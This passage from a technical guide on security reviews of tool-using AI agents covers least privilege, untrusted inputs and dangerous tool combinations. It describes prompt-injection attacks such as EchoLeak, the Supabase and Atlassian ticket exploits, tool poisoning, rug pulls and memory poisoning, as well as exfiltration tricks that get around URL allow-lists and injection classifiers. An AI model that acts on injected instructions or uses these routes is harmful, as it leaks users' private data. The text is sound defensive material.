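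Many MCP servers cannot act as the user because they don't establish who the user is. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. A fixed token can keep strangers out, but it gives individual users no standard way to log in and consent.

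Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One was a real customer-records system meant for internal use. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 audited servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger survey. The samples differ, and neither represents servers on private company networks. *Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools, across a pool of 640 servers, that run operating-system commands without requiring credentials. Anyone who can reach the address of a server with such a tool can use that server's permissions.

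### Estimating what the task needs

A reviewer can look up G, but determining N takes judgement. The most direct source for N is a written description of the task, which the reviewer can break down into actions and data. It helps to do this before looking at the existing permissions, because almost any permission can seem useful to someone trying to justify it. The description should cover both usual requests and uncommon work, such as handling a lost parcel.

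The developer can check the written list with trial runs, giving the agent realistic tasks in a test environment and logging the permissions it uses. Unused permissions become candidates for removal. Trial runs can expose needs missing from the list, but they can also miss rare ones. If one ticket in 100 requires the returns table, the chance that a random sample of 100 tickets includes no such ticket is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The developer would need about 300 tickets to bring that below 5%. A sample taken only in June would miss needs that arise only at Christmas, however large it was.

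An agent may also use a powerful tool in a trial when a weaker one would do, so a logged use does not prove that the permission is necessary. The reviewer should check whether the agent can still complete the same task without that permission.

Another approach is to compare a product with others of its kind. Longo and colleagues grouped Microsoft 365 apps into 24 topics by description, then looked for apps whose permissions were unusual within their topic. Unusual permission sets tended to be riskier. The method can suggest which apps to examine first, but it will miss excessive permissions that are common across the whole group. It also needs both a description and a list of permissions, which were available for only 1,069 of more than 8,000 apps.

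### Calculating the minimum with MiniScope

MiniScope calculates the permissions that a particular plan needs. The agent first lists the operations it intends to call. Each OAuth scope has a weight equal to the number of operations it allows, and a solver finds a set of scopes that allows every listed operation with the lowest total weight.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation and combining the results is simpler, but it can give too much access. Suppose scope A allows the first operation and four others, scope B allows the second operation and four different ones, and scope C allows both operations and four more. Choosing separately gives A and B, which together allow 10 operations, while C alone allows six. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorised by more than one scope.

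Zhu and colleagues also tested whether language models could do this job, giving each model a plan and the table of scopes and asking it to select the least privilege necessary. The three commercial models matched the solver in 70–83% of cases, and the two open models in 20–34%. The models did worse when scopes overlapped heavily or a plan involved several applications. For multi-application plans, GPT-5's selections allowed on average 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and those of Qwen3-30B, an open model, allowed 2.19 times as many. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

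The solver finds the minimum permissions for the plan it receives, even if the plan is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for permission to send and delete mail. The user has to notice that deletion was not part of the request. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. MiniScope also doesn't stop the agent from misusing a scope the user has already approved, for instance by sending a message to the wrong person.

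In a pre-release review, the calculation works best with a task list that the developer and reviewer have agreed on. It can then show whether a connector requests broader scopes than its functions require.

### Asking models to write the permission list

Coding agents are a harder case because it may become clear only during the task which files and commands are relevant. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested whether models could work out the necessary permissions in advance. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. A model uses each task's instruction and environment to write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the reference permissions, and programs checked whether the task still worked under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeded.

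The models often produced permission lists that left out permissions a later command required, while granting access to files that were sensitive or never used. A developer can't correct both errors by telling the model to grant more or less, because either instruction fixes one and worsens the other.

Giving the models more time to reason did not solve the problem. Each model made its own type of error more consistently, either granting too many permissions or writing a policy so tight that tasks failed. Yan and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult because a model must find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single attempt.

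They therefore split the work into two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists everything it might need, aiming for full coverage. It then checks how sensitive each entry is and whether there is a reason to keep it. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had tended to grant too little, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested. A reviewer working by hand can follow the same order, first collecting all plausible needs and then requiring a reason for each.

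### When there is more than one minimum

The formula for excess assumes that N is a single set. Xu tested this assumption using Microsoft's and Google's published tables of the operations each permission allows. A permission set was minimal if it was sufficient for the task and no other sufficient set allowed only part of what it allowed. About 30% of the tasks built from Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365 data, had two or more minimal sets, none contained in another. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these figures don't estimate how often deployed agents face the problem.

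The choice between minimal permissions can greatly affect how many operations an app can reach. An app that lists and creates permission grants in Microsoft 365 could use one permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) or another that reaches 11. Both are minimal because each allows something the other doesn't. Microsoft rates both at level 4, the top of its privilege scale, so a reviewer relying on that rating would see no difference between them.

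Xu then asked six frontier models to choose among sets of permissions that were each sufficient for a task. The models chose a minimal set in 99% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. These measures were the number of operations allowed, the number that change data, the number of services the permissions reach, and access to administrative functions. In a separate test with only minimal options, the models chose the narrowest one 54.6% of the time. Telling them how many operations each option allowed raised this to 79.9%.

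These results are much better than those on AuthBench, but the task is easier because Xu's models selected from a list of working options, while Yan and colleagues' models had to work out what was needed themselves. Software can sensibly list the sufficient options and what each can reach, leaving a person to choose which risk to accept. The reviewer should record that choice, since an excess of zero does not show whether the agent got the permission for 355 endpoints or the one for 11.

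### Permissions that outlast their use

A list of permissions can be correct for the whole task and still give the agent too much access at a particular step. Yu and colleagues measure this excess by counting the unnecessary permissions available at each step and adding up the counts.

The support agent's task has three steps, each requiring one permission: read the ticket, query the order and send the reply. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, two are unnecessary at every step, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it receives each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires after its step, the total is zero. The agent can complete the task in all three cases.

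Across 12 simulated workflows, the average totals were 26 for a fixed list of all the task's permissions, 13 for permissions added as needed, and zero for permissions that expired. In a small test with a real model, Qwen2 7B, a false delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The agent sent it in all nine runs where the permission was still available and in none of the three where it had expired. The expiring version relied on the researchers knowing exactly what each step needed, which a developer would rarely know for an open-ended agent.

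Over months, a system can also accumulate permissions it no longer needs. *MCP-38* describes servers that request scopes for new features but keep them after those features are removed. The inventory should therefore state why each permission is needed now, not just why it was first requested.

### Over-broad grants in real integrations

Zhu and colleagues used MiniScope to check connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. They compared the scopes each connector requested with the minimum for the functions it offered. The table gives the number of operations allowed in each case:

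| Service | ChatGPT: requested | ChatGPT: minimum | Claude: requested | Claude: minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not tested | Not tested |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar offered only read features, but their scopes also allowed changes and deletions. Claude's extra access to Google Drive came from an optional scope. Developers can't always fix this alone. Even the minimum access for the Gmail connector allowed 32 operations, because Google doesn't offer a narrower combination of scopes that covers the connector's functions. These results are from 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

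Excess permissions appear to be more common among database servers. Ma and colleagues examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases, comparing the privileges requested in the setup instructions with the operations in the code. They sorted both into three levels: reading data, changing data and administration. In 207 cases (81.5%), the requested level was higher than the level the code used. For 47 servers, the instructions specified root, superuser or all privileges, and 31 of those servers contained only `SELECT` and `INSERT` operations. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account to read three metadata tables.

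The 81.5% figure could overestimate or underestimate the excess. Some servers have a general query tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes. The comparison excluded operations that appear only at runtime, so some of the apparent excess may be access that users rely on. However, the three levels ignore tables and rows, so a server that needs to read one table but can read all of them would count as having no excess.

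Setup instructions also don't show which permissions people actually grant. An administrator may ignore the advice to use a superuser account, or may use one for a server whose instructions call for only read access. To check a particular agent, the reviewer can log in to the database with the credential the agent will use after release and list that account's permissions.

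## Finding the inputs that outsiders can write

Comparing permissions shows how much damage an agent could do, but not who could cause it. A model may follow instructions in anything it reads, so the reviewer also needs to list every source of text that can enter the context and find out who can write to each one. Some sources, such as incoming email, are obvious, but others, such as a notes field in a company's own database, are easy to miss because they look internal.

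### The trust test

The reviewer first asks the developer to name the trusted group, meaning the people whose instructions the agent may act on. For the online shop's support agent, this might be the developers and the managers of the support team. Customers are outsiders, even though they have accounts. The reviewer then asks three questions about each source:

1. Who can write to it?
2. Who can alter it later?
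3. Does its content reach the model?

An input is untrusted if its content reaches the model and anyone outside the trusted group can write or alter it.

The list of writers should include everyone who contributes text, not just the system's owner. A news page may also carry readers' comments and advertisements. Later changes matter too, because a page that was harmless during the review can change within an hour, and a supplier may be allowed to edit a document that staff wrote.

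Some content never reaches the model. For example, the software may use a ticket number only to look up a row, without adding the number to the model's context. File names and email subjects often do reach the model, although few people think of them as content. To check which fields get in, the reviewer can put a different nonsense word in each one, run the agent and search a log of the model's context. Finding a word proves that its field reaches the model, but a missing word doesn't prove the opposite, because the agent may not have used that field in that run.

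The table applies the test to common inputs:

| Input | Who can write it | Who can alter it later | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Site owners, commenters, advertisers | The same people, at any time | The agent fetches the page |
| Emails | Anyone who has the address | Usually nobody after delivery | The agent reads or searches the mailbox |
| Tickets | Customers and staff | Both, by adding replies | The agent opens the ticket |
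| Shared documents | Anyone with edit access, including guests | The same people, and anyone invited later | The agent opens or searches the files |
| Repository issues | On a public repository, usually anyone with an account | The author, commenters and maintainers | The agent reads the issue |
| Search results | Owners of the pages or files in the index | The same people | The search tool returns titles and extracts |
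| Tool outputs | The tool's operator and whoever supplied its data | Both | The software adds the result to the context |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | The developer, through an update | The software sends the tool list |
| Installed skills (reusable instructions for a task) | The skill's author | The author, or an agent that revises its own skills | The agent loads the skill |
| Stored memory | The agent, using anything it has read | The agent, in later sessions | The memory system retrieves an entry |
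| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and anyone whose text it has read | Each new message can differ | The software adds the message to the context |

Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* lists repository issues, support tickets and messages in monitored chat channels as content an attacker can shape. An agent that sorts or summarises this content has to read it, so the developer can't simply block it.

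Messages between agents need particular care because checking the sender's identity doesn't show where the content came from. If the support agent summarizes a ticket for a billing agent, the billing agent is reading a paraphrase of the customer's text. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list insecure communication between agents as a separate risk from poisoned memory and compromised components, and a reviewer who looks only at prompts and documents could miss all three.

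### Outsiders' text in internal systems

A system that only employees can log in to may still contain text written by outsiders. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) discusses a demonstration by General Analysis using the database service Supabase. In it, a developer asks an agent in the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent's database account bypasses row-level security, and the rows the agent reads contain messages from customers. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains that an attacker could use such a message to instruct the agent to copy private data into a field the attacker can see.

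Willison describes a similar attack on the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes work-tracking software. An outsider submits a support ticket containing instructions, an employee asks an AI tool to process it, and the tool carries out the instructions with the employee's privileges. Checking the employee's login doesn't prevent this, because the login is valid and doesn't identify who wrote the ticket.

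Labels supplied with a tool don't reliably show whether outsiders can write the content it returns, either. MCP servers can attach annotations to their tools, including one for whether a tool deals with an "open world" of outside entities. A post on these annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) notes that the meaning of "external" depends on the deployment, and advises treating anything a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content. But a tool marked as closed can also return untrusted content. A developer could reasonably mark the shop's database tool as closed because it contacts only the shop's database, yet the rows it returns may contain text that customers typed.

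### Labelling the support agent's inputs

The ticket text is untrusted because any customer can write it and the agent has to read it. The customer-notes field is a less obvious untrusted input. Suppose customers can save a note to their account, such as a request to leave parcels with a neighbour, and the shop stores it in the customers table. That table also holds customers' names, home addresses and phone numbers, so it contains both private data and untrusted text.

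A single query to that table can put both an outsider's instructions and other people's personal details into the context. Labeling the table only "private" would hide the risk of injection, and labeling it only "untrusted" would hide the risk of a leak. The reviewer should therefore label individual fields and allow a field or table to have both labels.

Removing the agent's unneeded access to the customers table would close off this input. The reviewer should still check the orders and deliveries tables, since the shop's checkout page may copy a customer's delivery instructions into them. Row-level security would also help, because without it a note from one customer can reach the agent while it works on another customer's ticket.

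### EchoLeak

An incoming email was the untrusted input in EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft 365. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about internal work, its normal search for relevant material could bring the email into its context. Copilot's answer could then disclose internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

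The attacker needed no access to Copilot, and the employee did not have to ask about the email. A reviewer should therefore assume that anything the agent's search can retrieve may reach the model, not only the items a user selects. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the researchers' email got past it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and said it knew of no customers attacked through it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper describes a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which also started with an email. In that case, the provider's servers sent the request carrying the data, so the victim's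 company might see no trace of it in its own monitoring.

Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Excluded messages can't influence the model, but Copilot may also miss an email the user needs.

### How untrusted influence spreads

A label on the original text is not enough, because the model can carry its influence into other text and actions. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe three ways this happens:

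- **Paraphrase:** The model rewrites the content and passes it to a tool. In one example, hidden text on a web page asks a research agent to include a patient's confidential details in a memo, using new wording. The details appear in the memo, but no sentence matches the original.
- **Tool choice:** The content changes which tool the model calls, without appearing in the call. A false procedure in a search result leads an agent to send its research to an outside address when it would normally have run some code.
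- **Storage:** The agent saves the content and uses it in a later session. One test agent stores a confidential forecast on the first day and includes it in a report three days later.

The support agent could be affected in the same ways. Suppose someone writes in a ticket that company policy requires checking all recent orders. The model might run a much broader query that contains none of the ticket's words, so searching the tool calls for copied text would find nothing.

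A cautious reviewer could treat everything the agent does after reading untrusted text as untrusted. This is safe, but it covers almost everything the support agent does, because every task begins with a ticket. More precise tracing would help the reviewer decide which actions to examine.

### Tracing influence with NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a tool that looks for such influence in the logs of completed runs. It is a form of taint analysis, which traces whether data from a chosen source can reach a chosen sink. A source is where data enters the agent, and a sink is a tool call where data leaves or something changes. NeuroTaint works in three steps:

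1. It builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and memory operations. When the agent stores text from a source, NeuroTaint saves a record of its origin, and restores that record when the agent retrieves the text.
2. At each sink, it compares the tool's arguments with the earlier sources. It looks for a unique marker it has added to the source, then for overlapping text, then for similar meaning, and finally for similar meaning in individual passages of a long document.
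3. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call with a neutral placeholder in place of the source. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports an influence.

The overlap score is the length of the longest sequence the two texts share in the same order, divided by the length of the shorter text. If an agent sends a 50-word email and the longest sequence it shares with a longer web page is 10 words, the score is 10 / 50 = 0.20. NeuroTaint would report this overlap because its usual threshold is 0.15.

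The researchers tested the method on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content was meant to influence a sink. In the other half, any sink call was meant to be independent of the source. They ran each scenario five times and took the majority result. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, which relies on labels for sources and sinks and on the known paths between tools.

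| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Share of alerts that were correct (precision) | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Share of influences found (recall) | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| F1, which combines precision and recall | 0.928 | 0.522 |

Ten scenarios involved content from sources that seemed trusted or had no label. NeuroTaint detected that content's influence in all ten, and FIDES in only one. This illustrates the danger of assuming that internal sources are safe.

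NeuroTaint's 13 misses included seven cases in which the agent had rewritten the content over several steps, and three in which the content had affected the agent's choice of action. Its false alarms came mainly from texts that shared a topic but had not influenced each other. It wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios designed to test this, but only one of 140 ordinary scenarios without influence. A support agent's logs would contain many such texts, since a reply about a late parcel resembles a ticket about one, so precision could be much lower in practice.

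There are other reasons to be cautious about the scores. According to the paper, "safe-control policies" used a stricter threshold for similar meaning, 0.95 instead of 0.60. If these policies covered the scenarios without influence, as their name suggests, the stricter threshold would have reduced false alarms in a way that is impossible on a real log, where nobody knows in advance which actions are safe. The comparison may also be unfair to FIDES. It raised no alerts on four frameworks, possibly because of a problem with the setup, and those frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses. On two older benchmarks that test for unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

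The main test used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models stopping some attacks before the sink, so the figure reflects both attacks the agent stopped and failures by the detector.

Before release, NeuroTaint can analyse only the runs that a tester has tried. It also reports influences without separating harmful ones from legitimate ones. A reply to a customer should depend on the customer's ticket, for example, so someone still has to decide which influences matter.

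### What gets into memory

Memory lets an outsider's text affect tasks long after the agent first read it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- An instruction tells the agent to remember something.
- The system prompt has a standing rule, such as to save useful facts.
- The agent summarises a session when it ends or when the context is full.
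- The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill.

Only the first needs an explicit command to save. Text can enter memory through the others just by looking useful, so a filter that searches for suspicious instructions may find nothing. Current systems have no robust way to record where an entry came from, so the agent later treats it as trusted knowledge. In tests on two agents, Dash and colleagues' attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average.

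Models can store false information very readily. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant invented facts about a user, and GPT-5.5 stored them up to 99.8% of the time. However, a stored entry does harm only if the system retrieves it and the model acts on it, and memory systems differ greatly at those stages.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured the stages separately. They added malicious text to one tool result in a series of tasks, then followed its effect on the tasks that came later. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna when all the tasks were of the same general kind, such as banking:

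| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

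Graphiti stored the text almost every time but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. In one run the researchers inspected, it had kept the exact text, but its search returned extracted facts that left the text out. Looking through stored entries can therefore reveal a problem without showing how likely it is to affect the agent. Attacks tailored to each memory system raised the success rate on later tasks by 2 to 31 percentage points.

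The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks were more varied. Success on later tasks ranged from zero for Letta to 5.3% for Memora. Even so, 45.2% of Memora's runs had at least one success, because each run included many tasks.

A review before release should use the same memory system the agent will use, with a realistic amount of history in it. The reviewer should also check whether each entry includes its source. If it doesn't, and the agent reads any untrusted text, the whole memory is an untrusted input.

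### Poisoned tool descriptions

A tool's description can influence the model before anyone uses the tool. *MCPTox* (2025) describes tool poisoning, a term from the company Invariant Labs, as an attack that puts malicious instructions in this description. The malicious server that exposed WhatsApp messages in the NSA's example worked this way. A reviewer therefore has to read the descriptions of all connected tools, including those the agent never calls. The reviewer should read the full text the model receives, not a shortened version on a settings page.

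*MCPTox* found that attacks written for ordinary content were much less effective when moved into tool descriptions. A test that uses only malicious emails or web pages is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a poisoned tool description.

Openly malicious descriptions appear to be rare in the official MCP registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no such descriptions. However, the scanner searched for known patterns, so it would miss disguised instructions. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, so the finding is weaker than the number of servers suggests.

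Annotations need the same scrutiny as descriptions. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### Tools that change after approval

Even a careful review of a tool's description covers only the version reviewed. *ETDI* (2025) describes the "rug pull", in which a provider maliciously changes a tool after the user has approved it. In its example, a tool that supplies a daily wallpaper later starts searching the user's documents and uploading some of them, under the same name and version number. Clients typically don't recheck the full definition before each call, so the user isn't asked to approve the change.

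Model Context Protocol gives limited protection when a server's list of tools changes. A server that has declared support for change notices should send one to clients, but a malicious server can withhold it.

Most server changes are probably routine, but they are common enough to make an old review unreliable. Kraishan examined 8,900 servers with more than one published version and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. The addresses of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host while the registry name stayed the same. Kraishan considers most of these moves ordinary migrations, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

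Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed all the servers in the registry over fixed periods, including those with only one version, and found slower change. Within 30 days, 11.9% of server records and 3.3% of descriptions had changed. However, these descriptions are short summaries of whole servers, and the registry doesn't record the tool descriptions that the model reads. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) looked at the tools themselves and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were deprecated.

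To detect such changes, the reviewer can save the complete definition of every tool, including its description and arguments, with a hash (a short code calculated from the text). If the hash later differs, the definition has changed and the approval no longer covers it. Fixing the version number is less reliable. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same calls to tools on 16 servers and found that seven tools gave different results from 22 days onward, although the recorded server versions had not changed. Some of these differences were harmless, since one tool reported current conditions.

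A hash of the definition would also miss a change in the tool's behaviour if the text stayed the same. The operator of a remote server can make such a change at any time. If that operator is outside the trusted group, the reviewer should treat the tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool's description was harmless during the review.

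## Finding dangerous combinations of inputs, data and actions

A reviewer can approve each of an agent's tools and still miss a serious problem, because some attacks need several tools. The online shop's support agent, for example, can read tickets, look up orders and send email. Reading tickets does little harm if the agent can do nothing else. Looking up orders is safe if no outsider can influence the lookup, and sending email can't leak customers' data if the agent has none to send. With all three abilities, the agent can read an attacker's instruction in a ticket, look up another customer's address and email it to the attacker, even though each tool works as its developer intended and each call carries a valid credential.

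A tool added after the review can also create a dangerous combination. An agent that reads tickets and customer records may have no way to send data out until a developer connects it to email, which can look like a small change. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the assessment whenever the agent's tools change.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three capabilities in one agent:

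- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images that an attacker controls to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry stolen data.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

Software companies have usually fixed this problem in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do that for users who connect tools from different suppliers, which MCP makes easy. A single tool can also provide all three capabilities, as the email plugin in OWASP's mailbox case did.

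Routes out are often the hardest capability to list. Any tool that requests a web page can put stolen data in the address it requests. Loading an image or showing the user a link to click can do the same. Developers often respond by restricting which addresses the agent can use, but Willison's collection *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2026) describes several ways around such restrictions:

- Anthropic's Claude app could open only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.
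- Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved sites, and Anthropic's own was among them. Researchers at Prompt Armor showed that injected instructions could make the agent upload files there, into an attacker's account.
- Salesforce's agent could load images from a list of trusted domains. One had expired, so researchers registered it and received customer data.

A reviewer should ask who could read the data at each permitted destination. Data can leak even through an approved one if an attacker can have an account there.

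### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft of data. An injected instruction can also delete records or make a payment, and neither requires the attacker to receive anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

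- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something outside the model, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person should approve its actions, or the developer should provide another reliable check.

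Meta adapted the name from a rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison explains that Chromium code should combine no more than two of these three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

The table compares how the two rules treat four invented agents:

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' email, searches the mailbox and sends messages | Flagged | Flagged |
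| Reads customers' tickets and can delete orders, but can't send anything out | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Reads public web pages and fills in forms, with no private data or logins | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Takes instructions only from staff and can delete a live database | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The last agent resembles the one in the Replit incident, where no attacker was involved. Meta says its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. An agent can therefore pass both tests and still have excessive agency.

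Meta illustrates its rule with Email-Bot, an invented assistant that reads, summarises and answers a user's mail. Developers could let it read only messages from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no sensitive data. They could also let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Each choice blocks the theft but makes the assistant less useful in a different way.

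### Objections to the rules

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covers changes of state, but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled any pair of properties "safe", even though an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. One of the rule's authors replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk", and the author described the rule as a minimum standard.

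The reply answers the objection, but the result then depends on what the reviewer counts as sensitive. Suppose an agent has no customer data but can send email from the shop's address. An attacker could use the agent to send convincing fraudulent messages to the shop's customers, so the reviewer should treat the mailbox as a sensitive system.

A more practical objection is that many useful agents need all three properties. The support agent has to read tickets, look up orders and reply. Meta accepts that some uses will be hard to fit within the rule, especially background work where waiting for approval would be disruptive. One partial solution is to change the agent's access during a session. An agent could research a question on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be one-way, because text from the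 web stays in the context and could still influence what the agent sends if it regained the ability to communicate.

Human approval, the main alternative, is often a weak safeguard. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says auto mode, its automatic check on the agent's actions, would have blocked 89% of the commands. The company has an interest in showing that its feature beats human review, but the result suggests that a reviewer should test an approval prompt before accepting it as a sufficient safeguard.

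Better models and automatic checks might also make these combinations acceptable. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode. None succeeded, which is much better than earlier systems did. An Anthropic employee suggested that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". But if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, zero successes in 720 would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

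Real attackers can also adapt to a defence. Willison reports that in 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. When they adjusted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of these defences. Strong test results are a good reason to choose a model, but the reviewer should still work out what an attacker could do if one attempt succeeded.

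### Toxic flow analysis

The two rules tell a reviewer which capabilities to look for, but not which tools an attacker would use or in what order. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, developed toxic flow analysis to find those sequences. A toxic flow is a possible sequence of tool calls in which untrusted input can lead to a leak or a harmful action. The analysis has three parts:

1. **Label the tools.** The labels record how far to trust what a tool returns, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out.
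2. **Build a graph of possible sequences.** Each tool is a point on the graph, and an arrow from one tool to another means that the agent could call the second after the first.
3. **Flag the dangerous sequences.** The software looks for paths that would break security, such as one from an untrusted source through private data to a route out, and scores them.

The labels for the support agent, with a column added for harmful changes, might look like this:

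| Tool | Can return untrusted text | Can return private data | Can send data out | Can make harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Yes | Yes, from other customers' tickets | No | No |
| `query_database` | Yes, from customer notes | Yes | Yes, by writing to a field customers can see | Yes |
| `send_email` | No | No | Yes | Yes, by sending false messages in the shop's name |
| `fetch_url` | Yes | No | Yes, in the web address | Usually not |

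One dangerous path runs from `read_ticket` through `query_database` to `send_email`. The database tool has all four labels, so an attacker could carry out a whole attack with it alone, as in the Supabase demonstration.

Invariant Labs argues that a reviewer has to consider every combination of tools, because an agent can choose any of them while it runs. The number of combinations doubles with each new tool, so four tools have 2⁴ = 16 and 30 tools have more than a billion. A graph makes the search manageable, because 30 tools have only 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs and software can build longer paths from those.

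In a basic agent, every tool's result goes into the same context, so any tool can follow any other. The graph therefore has an arrow between almost every pair of tools, and searching it mostly shows whether the agent has a tool with each dangerous label.

*X-AgentRed* (2026) adds more detail by recording what each tool requires and produces. The graph has an arrow from one tool to another only if a language model judges that the first tool's result could meet a requirement of the second. For example, an arrow could run from a tool that finds a customer's email address to a tool that needs one. An arrow doesn't guarantee that the second call will work, because the second tool may have other requirements.

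The analysis can also miss a flow if a label is wrong. For example, if the reviewer marks the database as trusted, the analysis won't find the path that starts from a customer's note. The trust labels for inputs therefore need to be correct before the analysis begins. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a filter that refuses any set of permissions that would complete the trifecta, and this filter also depends on correct labels.

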